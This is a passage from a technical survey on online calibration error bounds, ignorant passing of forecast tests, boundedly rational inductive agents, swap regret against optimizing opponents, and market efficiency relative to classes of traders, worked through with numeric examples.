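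*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains where the exponent 2/3 comes from. Suppose the forecaster knew the true chance of rain on each of T days and rounded it to one of m values. Rounding adds at most about T/m to the error. If the forecaster uses each value equally often, luck adds about √(T/m) per value, or √(mT) in total. The two parts balance when m is about T<sup>1/3</sup>, which makes each about T<sup>2/3</sup>. Over a million days, this means 100 values and an error of about 10,000 from each part. The minimax theorem then implies that a randomising forecaster can do as well without knowing the true chances.

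How much a trader can gain from a calibration error of 10,000 over a million days depends on how the error is spread across prices. If it is all at one price and in one direction, Vovk and colleagues' trader with ε at 0.005 multiplies its capital by at least e<sup>25</sup>, or about 70 billion. If the error is 100 at each of 100 prices, the same inequality guarantees only a 28% gain to a trader who bets at one of those prices. A trader who bet at all of them could still get rich, but only by guessing the error's direction correctly at nearly every price. A forecaster's calibration error over T days can therefore grow as fast as T<sup>2/3</sup> without making any trader rich.

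For more than two decades, nobody knew whether a forecaster could keep its calibration error growing more slowly than T<sup>2/3</sup>. Dagan and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can, with an exponent lower than 2/3 by a tiny, unspecified amount. The improvement comes from making errors that cancel. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on several days when the chance of rain was really 32%, so it has probably rained on more than 30% of those days. On a day when the chance is 28%, the forecaster can reduce the accumulated error by saying 30% again, although 28% would be more honest.

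Dai and Fishelson give the first explicit exponent below 2/3, which is 0.662942288. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the error over a million days by about 5%. Their proof uses the minimax theorem and doesn't supply an efficient forecasting method. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T<sup>2/3−ε</sup>) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) supplies one whose error grows more slowly than T<sup>2/3</sup>, but its running time grows roughly as T<sup>3.5</sup>, or at least 10<sup>21</sup> steps for a million days. Both results matter more for theory than for practice. Dagan and colleagues proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error below order T<sup>0.54389</sup>, so the best exponent is still unknown.

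Researchers have settled the exponent for multicalibration, a stronger requirement that forecasts be calibrated within each of several groups of days. These groups can depend on the data and on the forecast itself. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that three groups are enough to force an error of order T<sup>2/3</sup>. In the proof, the forecaster is told each day's true chance of rain. The three groups are the days when its forecast is clearly too high, the days when it is clearly too low, and the remaining days. Errors that are too high can no longer cancel errors that are too low, so the forecaster has to stay roughly at the true chance, and forecasts that do so still accumulate errors due to luck.

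If the groups depend only on the data and their number is fixed, multicalibration has the same exponent as ordinary calibration, because the forecaster can run a separate calibrated method for each combination of groups (at most eight methods for three groups). If the number of groups can grow like the cube of log T, the exponent goes back to 2/3.

Smooth calibration is more lenient, because it counts only errors that tests can detect when they vary gradually with the forecast. This is the same restriction that Garrabrant and colleagues place on traders. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* proves that the expected error must be at least of order √T, which matches a guarantee that Qiao and Zheng proved in 2024. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the results are:

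| Requirement | Best known guarantee | Proven minimum | Over a million days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | T<sup>0.6629</sup> | T<sup>0.5439</sup> | 9,500 guaranteed, at least 1,800 |
| Multicalibration, groups may depend on the forecast | T<sup>2/3</sup> | T<sup>2/3</sup> | 10,000 |
| Smooth calibration | T<sup>1/2</sup> | T<sup>1/2</sup> | 1,000 |

### Passing a test without knowing anything

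These forecasting methods use no knowledge of the weather. If someone who knows no meteorology can be calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, good calibration is not evidence of expertise.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes far beyond calibration. If a test gives its verdict after a finite number of days and has at least a 1 − ε chance, say 99%, of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some randomising forecaster who knows nothing about the weather also has at least a 1 − ε chance of passing, whatever the weather turns out to be. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, call this passing a test "ignorantly".

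We can see why by treating the test as a game against nature. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could announce them and pass. By the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter who commits first if both sides can randomise. So the forecaster has a random strategy that passes just as reliably against any weather.

Other theorists tried to avoid Sandroni's result by weakening his conditions. Dekel and Feinberg, and Olszewski and Sandroni, found tests that an ignorant forecaster can't pass. But some of these tests never reach a verdict in finite time, and some rely on the axiom of choice or the continuum hypothesis. They also use what the forecaster would have predicted if the weather had been different, which a real record of forecasts doesn't show. Olszewski and Sandroni later proved that without this information an ignorant forecaster can again pass, even if the test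 has no deadline.

The objection applies fully to LIA. Its market maker uses only the order it has to defeat, so LIA's success against every efficiently computable trader isn't enough to show that it understands mathematics.

### The cost of ignorance

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the forecaster's computing power, while Fortnow and Vohra study forecasters with such a limit. If a forecaster doesn't randomize its forecasts, we can choose each day's weather to be an outcome that it gives a probability of at most ½. After seven days, the forecaster has given this sequence a probability of at most 1/128. The test fails a forecaster only if exactly this sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability below 1%.

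Someone who knows the true probabilities almost always passes. If the true probability of the sequence is at least 1%, they forecast that and pass. If it is lower, they fail only if the sequence occurs, which has less than a 1% chance of happening. The original forecaster, however, fails whenever the sequence occurs. Fortnow and Vohra extend this construction to prove that for any time limit on forecasters, one test with a somewhat larger limit eventually fails all of them on a single sequence. Their argument is similar to the proof that a universal trader lies outside its own class.

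Their second test takes very little time to run, yet an ignorant forecaster would need extraordinary computing power to pass it. The test treats the first part of a sequence of 0s and 1s as a number, such as 8,633, and the rest as a proposed list of its prime factors. A forecaster fails if the list is correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave the list a probability below 1%. It is easy to check that 89 × 97 is 8,633 and that both factors are prime. Again, someone who knows the true probabilities has less than a 1% chance of failing.

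An ignorant forecaster must pass the test on every sequence, including the one that gives the correct factors of an enormous number, so it must give those factors a probability of at least 1%. Anyone could then draw random sequences from its forecasts and expect to find the factors within about 100 attempts. Nobody knows an efficient method for factoring large numbers, and much of cryptography depends on there being none. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that the ignorant forecaster needs "computational resources that beggar belief". They also construct a quick test that a forecaster can pass ignorantly only if it can solve every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

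This only partly answers the objection. A forecaster who knows nothing about the source of the data can still pass the test, but may need far more computation than the test uses. LIA uses more computation than any of the traders it defeats.

The factoring test checks the factors after they appear, but a trader has to bet beforehand, so it could profit from a forecaster's ignorance of the factors only by finding them itself. If factoring is hard, no efficiently computable trader can do this, so being inexploitable by efficient traders is less demanding than passing every efficient test.

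### What a forecaster gains by passing

Vovk distinguishes predictions that make statements about the world, which we can test and reject, from predictions that are decisions, which we judge by their losses. Passing every test in a class gives limited support to a forecast as a statement about the world, because a different forecaster might pass the same tests with different probabilities. Passing the tests gives much better support to decisions based on the forecast.

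Suppose carrying an umbrella costs $1 in inconvenience and getting wet costs $4. Carrying the umbrella then makes sense when the chance of rain is above 25%. Someone who follows this rule using a forecaster's prices may later wonder whether they should have left the umbrella at home on the days they carried it. That would have saved $1 on each dry day and lost $3 on each rainy one. A trader who sold one share of "rain" at the forecaster's price p on each of those days would have gained p dollars when it was dry and lost 1 − p dollars when it rained. Since p was above ¼ on all of those days, four times the trader's total profit is more than the person would have saved overall.

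If the forecaster's prices keep that trader's average profit from staying above zero, leaving the umbrella at home can't have been better by any lasting average amount. This holds even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather. But to be sure the prices will keep limiting the trader's profit, we need to know how the forecaster sets them, because a good record alone doesn't guarantee it.

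## Learners that choose actions

Someone who leaves an umbrella at home still sees whether it rains, so they learn what carrying it would have been worth. But most choices reveal less. A driver who takes the motorway learns how long it takes, but not how long the coastal road would have taken. If a critic claims that the coastal road is faster, the driver has to take it to test the claim.

Betting doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a forecaster charges 1 cent for a share of "the coastal road is faster", conditional on the driver taking it, so the driver always takes the motorway instead. A trader who knows this price is too low can buy shares, but every bet is cancelled because the driver doesn't take the coastal road. The trader never wins, so the price can stay wrong forever.

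*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces the trader with a critic whose advice the agent can test by following it. In each round, the agent chooses one option from a finite list and receives a reward between $0 and $1. It aims only for a high reward in the current round.

They leave the rewards of the other options undefined, because those rewards may depend on the agent. In one example, option A pays 50 cents. Option B pays $1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, takes A, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every consequence of its own program would know which option it was about to take and would see that the other was worth more. An agent that learns from experience avoids this contradiction, because it finds that taking A always pays 50 cents and taking B always pays nothing.

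### Promises and tests

In this theory, a hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also announces an estimate of its reward each time it takes an option. Let e<sub>t</sub> be the agent's estimate in round t, r<sub>t</sub> its reward, and h<sub>t</sub> the reward promised by a hypothesis h.

The first condition is that the agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. For every ε above zero, there must be a round after which

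((e<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>) + … + (e<sub>T</sub> − r<sub>T</sub>)) / T ≤ ε

for every T.

The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. Hypothesis h outpromises the agent in round t if h<sub>t</sub> > e<sub>t</sub>. A test set M for h is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that h recommended, and the record of h up to round T is

R<sub>T</sub> = the sum of (r<sub>t</sub> − h<sub>t</sub>) over all rounds t in M with t ≤ T.

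The agent covers h if h outpromises it only finitely often, or if R<sub>T</sub> tends to minus infinity as T runs through the rounds in which h outpromises it. To cover h while continually turning down its higher promises, the agent must test h repeatedly and find that its total shortfall grows without bound.

An agent that meets the first condition and covers every hypothesis in a class is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for that class. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since an agent that always estimates $0 never overestimates, and no hypothesis can promise more than an agent that always estimates $1.

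The following example shows how the conditions work together. In every round, the agent can take a safe 60 cents or gamble on a remote binary digit of π that pays $1 if it is a 1. One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 60 cents. The safe option always pays exactly that, so the hypothesis's record is zero on any test set, and its promise can exceed the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds. The agent's estimates are therefore at least 60 cents from some round on, and by the first condition it must earn at least that much on average. If nothing the agent can compute predicts the digits, gambling earns only 50 cents on average, so the agent has to take the safe option in almost all rounds.

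The same argument proves a general theorem. If the agent can efficiently compute an amount L<sub>t</sub> and identify an option that always pays at least that much when taken, its average reward in the long run will be at least the average of L<sub>t</sub>. Nobody can therefore keep taking money from a BRIA that could choose a known payoff instead. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for options whose payoffs only look random.

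An agent that ignores promises and follows whichever rule has earned the most when tried can choose the worse rule, because it may have tried the rules on different problems. Suppose the options are 20 and 40 cents in poor rounds, and 60 and 90 cents in rich rounds. A rule that always takes the larger amount earns 40 cents per test if the agent tests it only in poor rounds. A rule that takes the smaller amount in rich rounds earns 60 cents per test there, so it looks better. Promises correct for this because the first rule can promise, and deliver, 40 cents in poor rounds and 90 cents in rich ones.

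### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account, and the round proceeds as follows:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
2. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
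4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

In the example with the digits of π, let the "safe" hypothesis promise 60 cents and start with 70, and let the "digit" hypothesis promise 90 cents and start with 80. The allowances in the three rounds are 4, 3 and 2 cents for each hypothesis, and the digits in the first two rounds are 1 and 0:

| Round | Bid of "safe" | Bid of "digit" | Reward | Wealth of "safe" afterwards | Wealth of "digit" afterwards |
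|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 70 cents | 80 cents |
| 1 | 60 cents | 80 cents | $1.00 | 74 cents | $1.04 |
| 2 | 60 cents | 90 cents | $0 | 77 cents | 17 cents |
| 3 | 60 cents | 17 cents | 60 cents | 79 cents | 19 cents |

In round 1, the "digit" hypothesis can't afford to bid the full amount it promises, but it still wins and makes 20 cents. In round 2 it loses 90 cents. In round 3 it can bid only 17 cents, so "safe" wins, pays 60 cents and gets 60 back. The "digit" hypothesis will get another test once its allowances bring its balance above 60 cents.

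The accounts show why the agent doesn't overestimate on average in the long run. Its three estimates add up to $2.30 and its rewards to $1.60, so it overestimated by 70 cents. The accounts lost the same 70 cents, since they started with $1.50, received 18 cents in allowances and ended with 98 cents. No hypothesis can go into debt, so the total overestimate never exceeds the starting wealth plus all the allowances. The rule for allowances makes their average per round tend to zero, so the average overestimate can be no higher than zero in the long run.

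To ensure coverage, the allowances must also give every hypothesis an unlimited total over time. Suppose a hypothesis promised more than the agent's estimate infinitely often but won only finitely often. It would eventually save more than $1 and could then afford any promise. The next time it promised more than the estimate, it would also bid more than the estimate, which is impossible because the estimate is the winning bid. So a hypothesis that promises more than the estimate infinitely often must win infinitely often, and the rounds it wins form its test set. Whenever it promises more than the estimate, its wealth must be below $1. Its wealth is at least its total allowances plus its record, so at those times its record must be below $1 minus its total allowances, which tends to minus infinity.

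### Slightly more computation than the class

Suppose a program can list the hypotheses and each takes at most some constant times g(t) steps in round t. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA for this class needs at most a constant times g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can be almost any function that tends to infinity, however slowly. For example, if the hypotheses take about t² steps, the agent needs only about t² × log log t. It introduces new hypotheses gradually enough that it runs only a few in each round.

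The agent can't do without the extra factor, by the diagonal argument that also kept the universal trader out of its class. If a hypothesis had time to run the agent's program, it could promise $1 and recommend an option that the agent wasn't going to take. It would keep outpromising the agent without ever getting a test. (This assumes that the agent has at least two options and estimates less than $1 infinitely often.)

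The auction takes far less computation than LIA's search for prices, because it only has to find the highest bid, but it also guarantees less. LIA's prices become coherent in the limit, while Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a version of their criterion could imply anything similar. A BRIA may also keep overestimating forever, as long as its average overestimate goes to zero, whereas a logical inductor can't lose money to an efficiently computable trader indefinitely, however slowly.

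### Earned wealth and fixed weights

TradingFirm, which uses fixed weights, can permanently stop a copy that runs out of budget, because copies with larger budgets are trading at the same time. But an agent can follow only one recommendation per round. If it permanently banned a hypothesis, that hypothesis could never show that its option had improved, so the auction has to keep giving failed hypotheses another chance.

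Wealth in the auction limits what a hypothesis can bid, but it doesn't weight the hypothesis's recommendations. Since no promise exceeds $1, a hypothesis with $50 has no more influence over a single round than one with $1. It can be wrong for longer, though, since it could recommend worthless options and promise $1 for 50 rounds in a row before it ran out of money. The agent still does well on average in the long run because, apart from allowances, the hypothesis can only have earned the $50 by delivering more than it bid.

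The size of the allowances determines how soon new hypotheses are tested. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. All the allowances then total only about $24 over a million rounds, so the agent barely overestimates. But if the other hypotheses bid 60 cents, the tenth hypothesis needs roughly 10<sup>26</sup> rounds to accumulate enough for its first test. Allowances of 1/(√n × i²) dollars also meet the requirements and shorten this wait to about 950 rounds, but they total about $3,300 over a million rounds, which allows an average overestimate of a third of a cent per round.

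### Regret for options not taken

With options A and B above, every agent that doesn't randomise has a regret of 50 cents in every round. If it takes A, B would have paid $1, and if it takes B, A would have paid 50 cents. Standard methods such as Exp4, which chooses at random according to weights on its advisers, make the average regret approach zero, as long as the environment can't predict the random numbers.

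Oesterheld and colleagues argue against making low regret a requirement of rationality, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 25 cents plus p × 50 cents, and option 2 pays p × 25 cents more than option 1. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 75 cents a round and has a regret of 25 cents. An agent that always takes option 2 gets 25 cents and has no regret, so minimising regret costs the agent 50 cents a round. A BRIA that doesn't randomise learns to take option 1, because a hypothesis that predicts 75 cents for it is correct every time the BRIA takes that option.

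Decision theorists disagree about what is rational in Newcomb's problem, so the example won't persuade everyone. But it does show that regret compares an agent's rewards with rewards it may have had no way of getting.

### Agents that learn to cooperate

The difference also matters when two BRIAs play each other. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 60 cents if both cooperate and 20 cents if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets $1 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so no-regret learners end up defecting. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can come to cooperate in almost every round.

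In this construction, both agents always estimate, say, 50 cents and usually cooperate. In rare, randomly chosen rounds, one agent tests every hypothesis that promises more than 50 cents and recommends a particular action, and the other responds by defecting, which is worst for the tester. The tester then gets at most 20 cents, so the record of a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 90 cents tends to minus infinity.

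Following this hypothesis would have earned the promised reward in any ordinary round, when the other agent was cooperating. The coverage condition doesn't count those rounds because the agent didn't follow the hypothesis in them. A test can therefore satisfy the definition without being representative, and the theorem shows only that two BRIAs can cooperate, not that they would if they were built separately.

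More generally, two BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. Conversely, every BRIA that covers the simplest hypotheses gets at least its maximin payoff on average. That payoff can be very low, as in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and one wins $1 if the coins match, the other if they differ. Any fixed action could lose every time, so the maximin payoff is zero, although a player who tosses a coin wins half the time on average.

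### Exploiting a learner

In the literature on repeated games, a learner is up against an optimizer, an opponent that knows how the learner works and plans ahead. Let V be the most that the optimizer can earn per round, on average, by committing in advance to one strategy, possibly a random one, to which the learner then responds as well as it can. Economists call V the Stackelberg value. The optimizer exploits the learner if its average payoff stays above V by some fixed amount, however long they play. (Many researchers call this manipulation. It is a different notion from exploiting a market, which involves no commitment value and allows profit to grow more slowly than time.)

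V is a natural benchmark because the optimizer can get it against any no-regret learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the optimizer can get as close to V as it likes by playing one fixed strategy while the learner discovers the best response.

In matching pennies, V is 50 cents. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) point out in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* that an optimizer that can run the learner's program earns $1 a round if the learner doesn't randomise. The auction agent doesn't randomise, so it loses every round to such an optimizer. It still satisfies both BRIA conditions, because its estimates fall towards zero along with its rewards.

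Randomising and having no regret aren't enough either. Deng and colleagues prove this with a game like the following, in which the optimizer chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's, in dollars:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.10 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the optimizer commits to playing Top less than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses $2. If it plays Top between half and ten elevenths of the time, the learner plays Right, and the optimizer earns nothing at best. If it plays Top more often than that, the learner plays Left, and the optimizer again earns nothing. So V is zero.

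Now let the optimizer play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far:

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns | What Left, Middle and Right would have earned by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | $0 | $50 | $50, −$500, $0 |
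| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | $0 | −$50 | $0, −$450, $0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | $900 | $0 | −$450, $0, $0 |

The optimizer earns 90 cents a round, although V is zero. The learner has no regret, because it earned nothing and no single column would have earned more. It mistakenly played Right for 450 rounds in which Middle would have paid $1 each time, because Middle's total still included the $500 it would have lost in the first half.

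Real no-regret learners randomize, but many common ones, including multiplicative weights, almost never choose an action whose past total is far behind the best. Deng and colleagues call these learners mean-based and show that the same plan works against all of them.

### Swap regret

Swap regret measures the mistake in this example. If the optimizer plays a<sub>t</sub> and the learner plays b<sub>t</sub> in round t, and u is the learner's payoff, then its swap regret after T rounds is the largest value, over all rules π that replace each action with an action, of

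the sum of u(π(b<sub>t</sub>), a<sub>t</sub>) − u(b<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) over t = 1, …, T.

Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every action with a single fixed action. "Leave the umbrella at home on the days when you carried it" is a swap, and so is "play Middle whenever you played Right". The learner would have gained $450 by following the second rule, so its swap regret is $450. A learner has no swap regret if its expected swap regret divided by T tends to zero against every opponent.

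*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why the optimizer's plan would fail against such a learner. The learner keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record that excludes the first 500 rounds, so Middle looks better almost at once. The learner then moves to Middle, and the optimizer loses $2 a round.

Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can exploit a learner with no swap regret. In the rounds when the learner played Right, the optimizer played some mixture of Top and Bottom. Right was nearly a best response to that mixture, because the learner couldn't have gained much by swapping Right for something else. The optimizer could have committed to the same mixture in advance, so it averaged little more than V in those rounds. The same argument applies to the rounds when the learner played Left or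 Middle, so the optimizer averaged little more than V over the whole game.

The optimizer can earn much more than V even when the learner's swap regret is small. In an example of Hartline's, the optimizer earns $1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns 1 cent if it responds to Up with Right, and nothing otherwise. V is zero, but if the learner always plays Left against Up, the optimizer earns $1 a round while the learner's swap regret is only 1 cent a round. Low swap regret protects the learner only when it averages well below a cent a round.

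*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows the converse, that if a learner's swap regret can grow in proportion to time, an optimizer can exploit the learner in some game. The proof turns a sequence of payoffs on which the learner has swap regret R into a game where V is at most zero and the optimizer earns R/2.

Exploitation, as defined here, measures the optimizer's gain and not the learner's loss. The learner in the example broke even, as it would have if the optimizer had committed to an even mixture. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this limitation by showing that, for any learner whose swap regret grows in proportion to time, there is some optimizer against which it would have earned more by using any method with no swap regret.

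According to Deng and colleagues, ordinary no-regret learning is enough when the learner has only two actions, or when the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, as in matching pennies. Even then, the optimizer's gains can grow without limit, though more slowly. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs optimizer strategies for zero-sum games against a standard family of learners with a known learning rate η. Over T rounds, the optimizer's surplus is at least of order 1/η or ηT, whichever is larger. The learner's best choice is η near 1/√T, which still leaves the optimizer a surplus of order √T.

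### Beyond simple payoff tables

In games where players have private information or move several times, it is unclear what a swap is. Suppose a poker player bets half the time, whether their hand is strong or weak. We can describe this as a mixture of "always bet" and "never bet", or as a mixture of "bet only with a strong hand" and "bet only with a weak hand". A rule that swaps "always bet" for something else changes the player's behaviour under the first description but not under the second.

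One solution is to have the learner choose a plan that covers every possible situation, and to apply swap regret to these plans. This prevents exploitation, but the number of plans can be enormous. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) compares the number of rounds needed to bring average swap regret down to ε. With N actions in a simple payoff table, about N/ε² rounds are enough. In games with several moves, the paper constructs an adversary that keeps any learner's average swap regret above order 1/(log T)<sup>6</sup> after T rounds, so the number of rounds needed grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

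Arunachaleswaran and colleagues avoid this with a weaker measure they call profile swap regret. They record how often each combination of the two players' behaviour occurred over the whole game. They then split this record into imaginary episodes in which each player sticks to one strategy, and add up what the learner could have gained by playing its best response in each episode. Profile swap regret is the smallest total that any such split gives.

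If the total is zero, the game looks like a series of episodes in which the learner responded perfectly to a fixed strategy. The optimizer can't earn more than V in any such episode, so it can't do so overall. If the average total doesn't tend to zero, some choice of payoffs for the optimizer makes the learner exploitable. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues thus prove that learners with no profile swap regret are exactly the ones that no optimizer can exploit. They also give an efficient method that keeps profile swap regret to order √T, even though calculating it for a finished game is NP-hard and nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

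Several learners can be exploitable together even if each has no swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues give the example of sellers whose pricing programs face the owner of an online marketplace (*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, 2026). If the sellers could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner. Without shared numbers, each seller randomises independently in each round, and the owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time. Collina and colleagues construct methods that protect the sellers jointly if all of them use the methods, but the sellers must compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no seller can do better by changing only its own) in every round. Collina and colleagues also prove that no fast method can give both this protection and low regret in every game unless a fast method exists for finding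 Nash equilibria, which computer scientists think unlikely.

A learner with a budget can be protected from exploitation even though no method can guarantee it vanishing regret against every opponent. An advertiser with a fixed budget for a whole campaign, for example, may spend it too early or save it for opportunities that never come. Fikioris and colleagues construct a learner that no optimizer can exploit. Their benchmark is slightly higher than V, because an optimizer with its own budget can gain by committing to two strategies in succession. Their learner keeps the optimizer within order √T of this benchmark and has low regret during any long stretch in which the optimizer sticks to one strategy.

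Their learner has to randomise to handle cases like matching pennies. Earlier work by the same researchers showed that a simple deterministic rule is enough in second-price auctions, under a mild assumption. The rule lowers the advertiser's bids after overspending and raises them after underspending.

### Neither guarantee implies the other

A BRIA can have high swap regret. The two cooperating agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each get 60 cents a round, but defecting against the same moves would have paid $1, so each has a swap regret of about 40 cents a round. In matching pennies, an optimizer that runs the auction agent's program wins the full $1 every round.

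A learner with no swap regret can fail to be a BRIA. Suppose option A pays $1 in odd rounds and nothing in even rounds, while option B does the reverse. A learner that always takes A earns 50 cents on average and has no swap regret, because always taking B would have earned the same. It can switch to a standard no-swap-regret method if the pattern breaks, so the guarantee holds on every sequence. But a simple hypothesis recommends A in odd rounds and B in even ones, and promises $1. That promise is accurate whenever the learner takes the recommended option. To cover this hypothesis, the learner would have to estimate $1 in all but finitely many rounds, and would then overestimate by 50 cents on average.

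A BRIA thus has no protection against an opponent that can predict its choices, beyond the small reward it could guarantee by always taking the same action. A learner with no swap regret is protected against such an opponent if it can randomise and can find out what rewards its other actions would have brought. But it may miss any pattern that its own past actions don't reveal, even one that is easy to compute. It may also give up rewards that depend on how it chooses, such as the 50 cents a round in the version of Newcomb's problem described earlier.

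## Market efficiency relative to a class of traders

The forecasters described so far set their own prices, but in a financial market, prices come from the traders. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone can reliably beat the market. According to the efficient market hypothesis, which Eugene Fama did much to develop, prices fully reflect available information. In the weak form, this information consists only of past prices, so nobody can profit reliably by studying them. The semi-strong form adds all other public information, and the strong form adds inside information.

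### Profit or payment for risk

Suppose stocks in small companies earn 9% a year while the whole market earns 6%. Small companies may be underpriced, which would count against the hypothesis. But investors may know that these stocks are riskier and want the extra three percentage points for holding them, in which case the prices are right. To tell the difference, an economist needs a model of how much return a given risk should earn, and if prices fail the test, the model may be wrong rather than the hypothesis. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

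Inexploitability doesn't require such a model, since it only compares a trader's possible losses with its possible gains. But it is too strict when applied directly to stocks. Someone who puts $100 into a fund that tracks the whole market can't lose more than $100, and their gains have no limit if the economy keeps growing. This investor exploits the market by the definition used so far, but few economists would call the market inefficient for that reason.

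Shafer and Vovk avoid this by measuring a trader's capital relative to an index of the whole market, so someone who just holds the index never gains anything. Their version of the hypothesis is that no strategy that is chosen in advance, starts with fixed capital and never goes into debt will beat the index by a large factor. A trader who ends up with 20 times as much as the index investor provides evidence against the hypothesis.

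The hypothesis also implies how much extra return investors should get for the risk of holding the index. Suppose the index returns m a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of s. A trader keeps f times its wealth in the index, borrowing if f is more than 1. If it adjusts its holding continuously, the logarithm of its wealth grows faster than that of cash by about

fm − f²s²/2

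a year. This is greatest when f is m/s². Unless m/s² is 1, a trader who keeps to that value will eventually beat the index by any factor, so the hypothesis implies that m is about s². Vovk derived this relation for an index that follows the Black–Scholes model, the standard random model of prices in finance. If s is 20%, then m should be about 4%. If m were 8% instead, a trader with f equal to 2 would grow its wealth two percentage points a year faster than the index. It would still need a century to get 7.4 times as far, so violations of this kind could go unnoticed for a long time.

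Some investors seem to have done far better. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) cites the Medallion fund, which averaged 39.9% a year after fees from 1989 to 2022. A dollar compounding at that rate would have become about $90,000, compared with about $26 at 10% a year, so the fund's factor would be roughly 3,500. Such a factor would be strong evidence if someone had picked this fund in 1989. But people cite the fund because it did so well, and Ville's inequality doesn't rule out that one of 10,000 funds reaches a factor of 3,500 by luck.

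### Efficient for some traders and not for others

*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines a market as efficient with respect to a given amount of a resource, such as time or memory, if no strategy limited to that amount can make a profit. This definition has the same form as inexploitability relative to a class. A market can then be efficient for an amateur but not for a hedge fund with better computers, so Medallion's profits would not show that prices were wrong for everyone.

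Their model has one good, whose price moves follow a repeating pattern. A trader with memory m sees the last m moves and bets on whether the next one will be up or down. It scores 1 for a correct bet and −1 for a wrong one, whatever the size of the move.

Suppose, for example, that the price moves by $1 a day in a three-day cycle. On each of the first two days, a coin toss decides the direction. On the third, the price rises if the two previous moves were the same and falls if they differed. A trader that remembers only one move can do no better than chance, because any two successive moves are independent. A trader that remembers two moves can apply the third day's rule every day, without knowing where it is in the cycle. This trader is always right on the third day and right half the time on the other two, so it wins two thirds of its bets. If it stakes a third of its capital each time,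 it gets rich with probability 1 and never goes into debt. Hasanhodzic and colleagues use longer cycles of this kind to prove that, for every m, some market is efficient for traders with memory m but not for traders with memory m + 1.

Weinberger classifies markets by the kind of machine that can profit from them, from finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, up to general computers. He also recalls that when he joined HSBC in 1992, one trader's whole job was to find cases where buying a currency by way of a third currency was cheaper than buying it directly. Some months later, the bank had to reassign this trader because its systems had become too slow to catch such cases. The market had become efficient for HSBC, although faster traders can sometimes still profit from it.

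A weak trader who uses up its own opportunities can increase the opportunities left for stronger traders. In Hasanhodzic and colleagues' model, a trader who expects a rise buys before it and sells after it, which makes the rise slightly smaller. A mistaken bet makes the move larger, and in some patterns the same move grows cycle after cycle, which they compare to a bubble.

In one constructed price pattern, two stretches look alike to a trader with a long memory but end in opposite moves, so this trader earns only 2 points per cycle, from other moves. A trader with a shorter memory can predict a move of size 30 in one stretch but not the matching move in the other. Its trades reduce the first move to 29, which lets the long-memory trader tell the stretches apart and earn 4 points per cycle. If another long-memory trader had gone first instead, it would have reduced both moves to 29. The stretches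 would still have looked alike, and the second long-memory trader would still have earned only 2 points.

The pattern is artificial, the traders take turns, and the points don't reflect how much money each bet makes. Still, the example shows that trading can make a market less efficient for one class of traders while making it more efficient for another.

### Do efficient markets require P = NP?

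P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. Maymin (2010) argues in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* that P and NP are the same if markets are even weak-form efficient.

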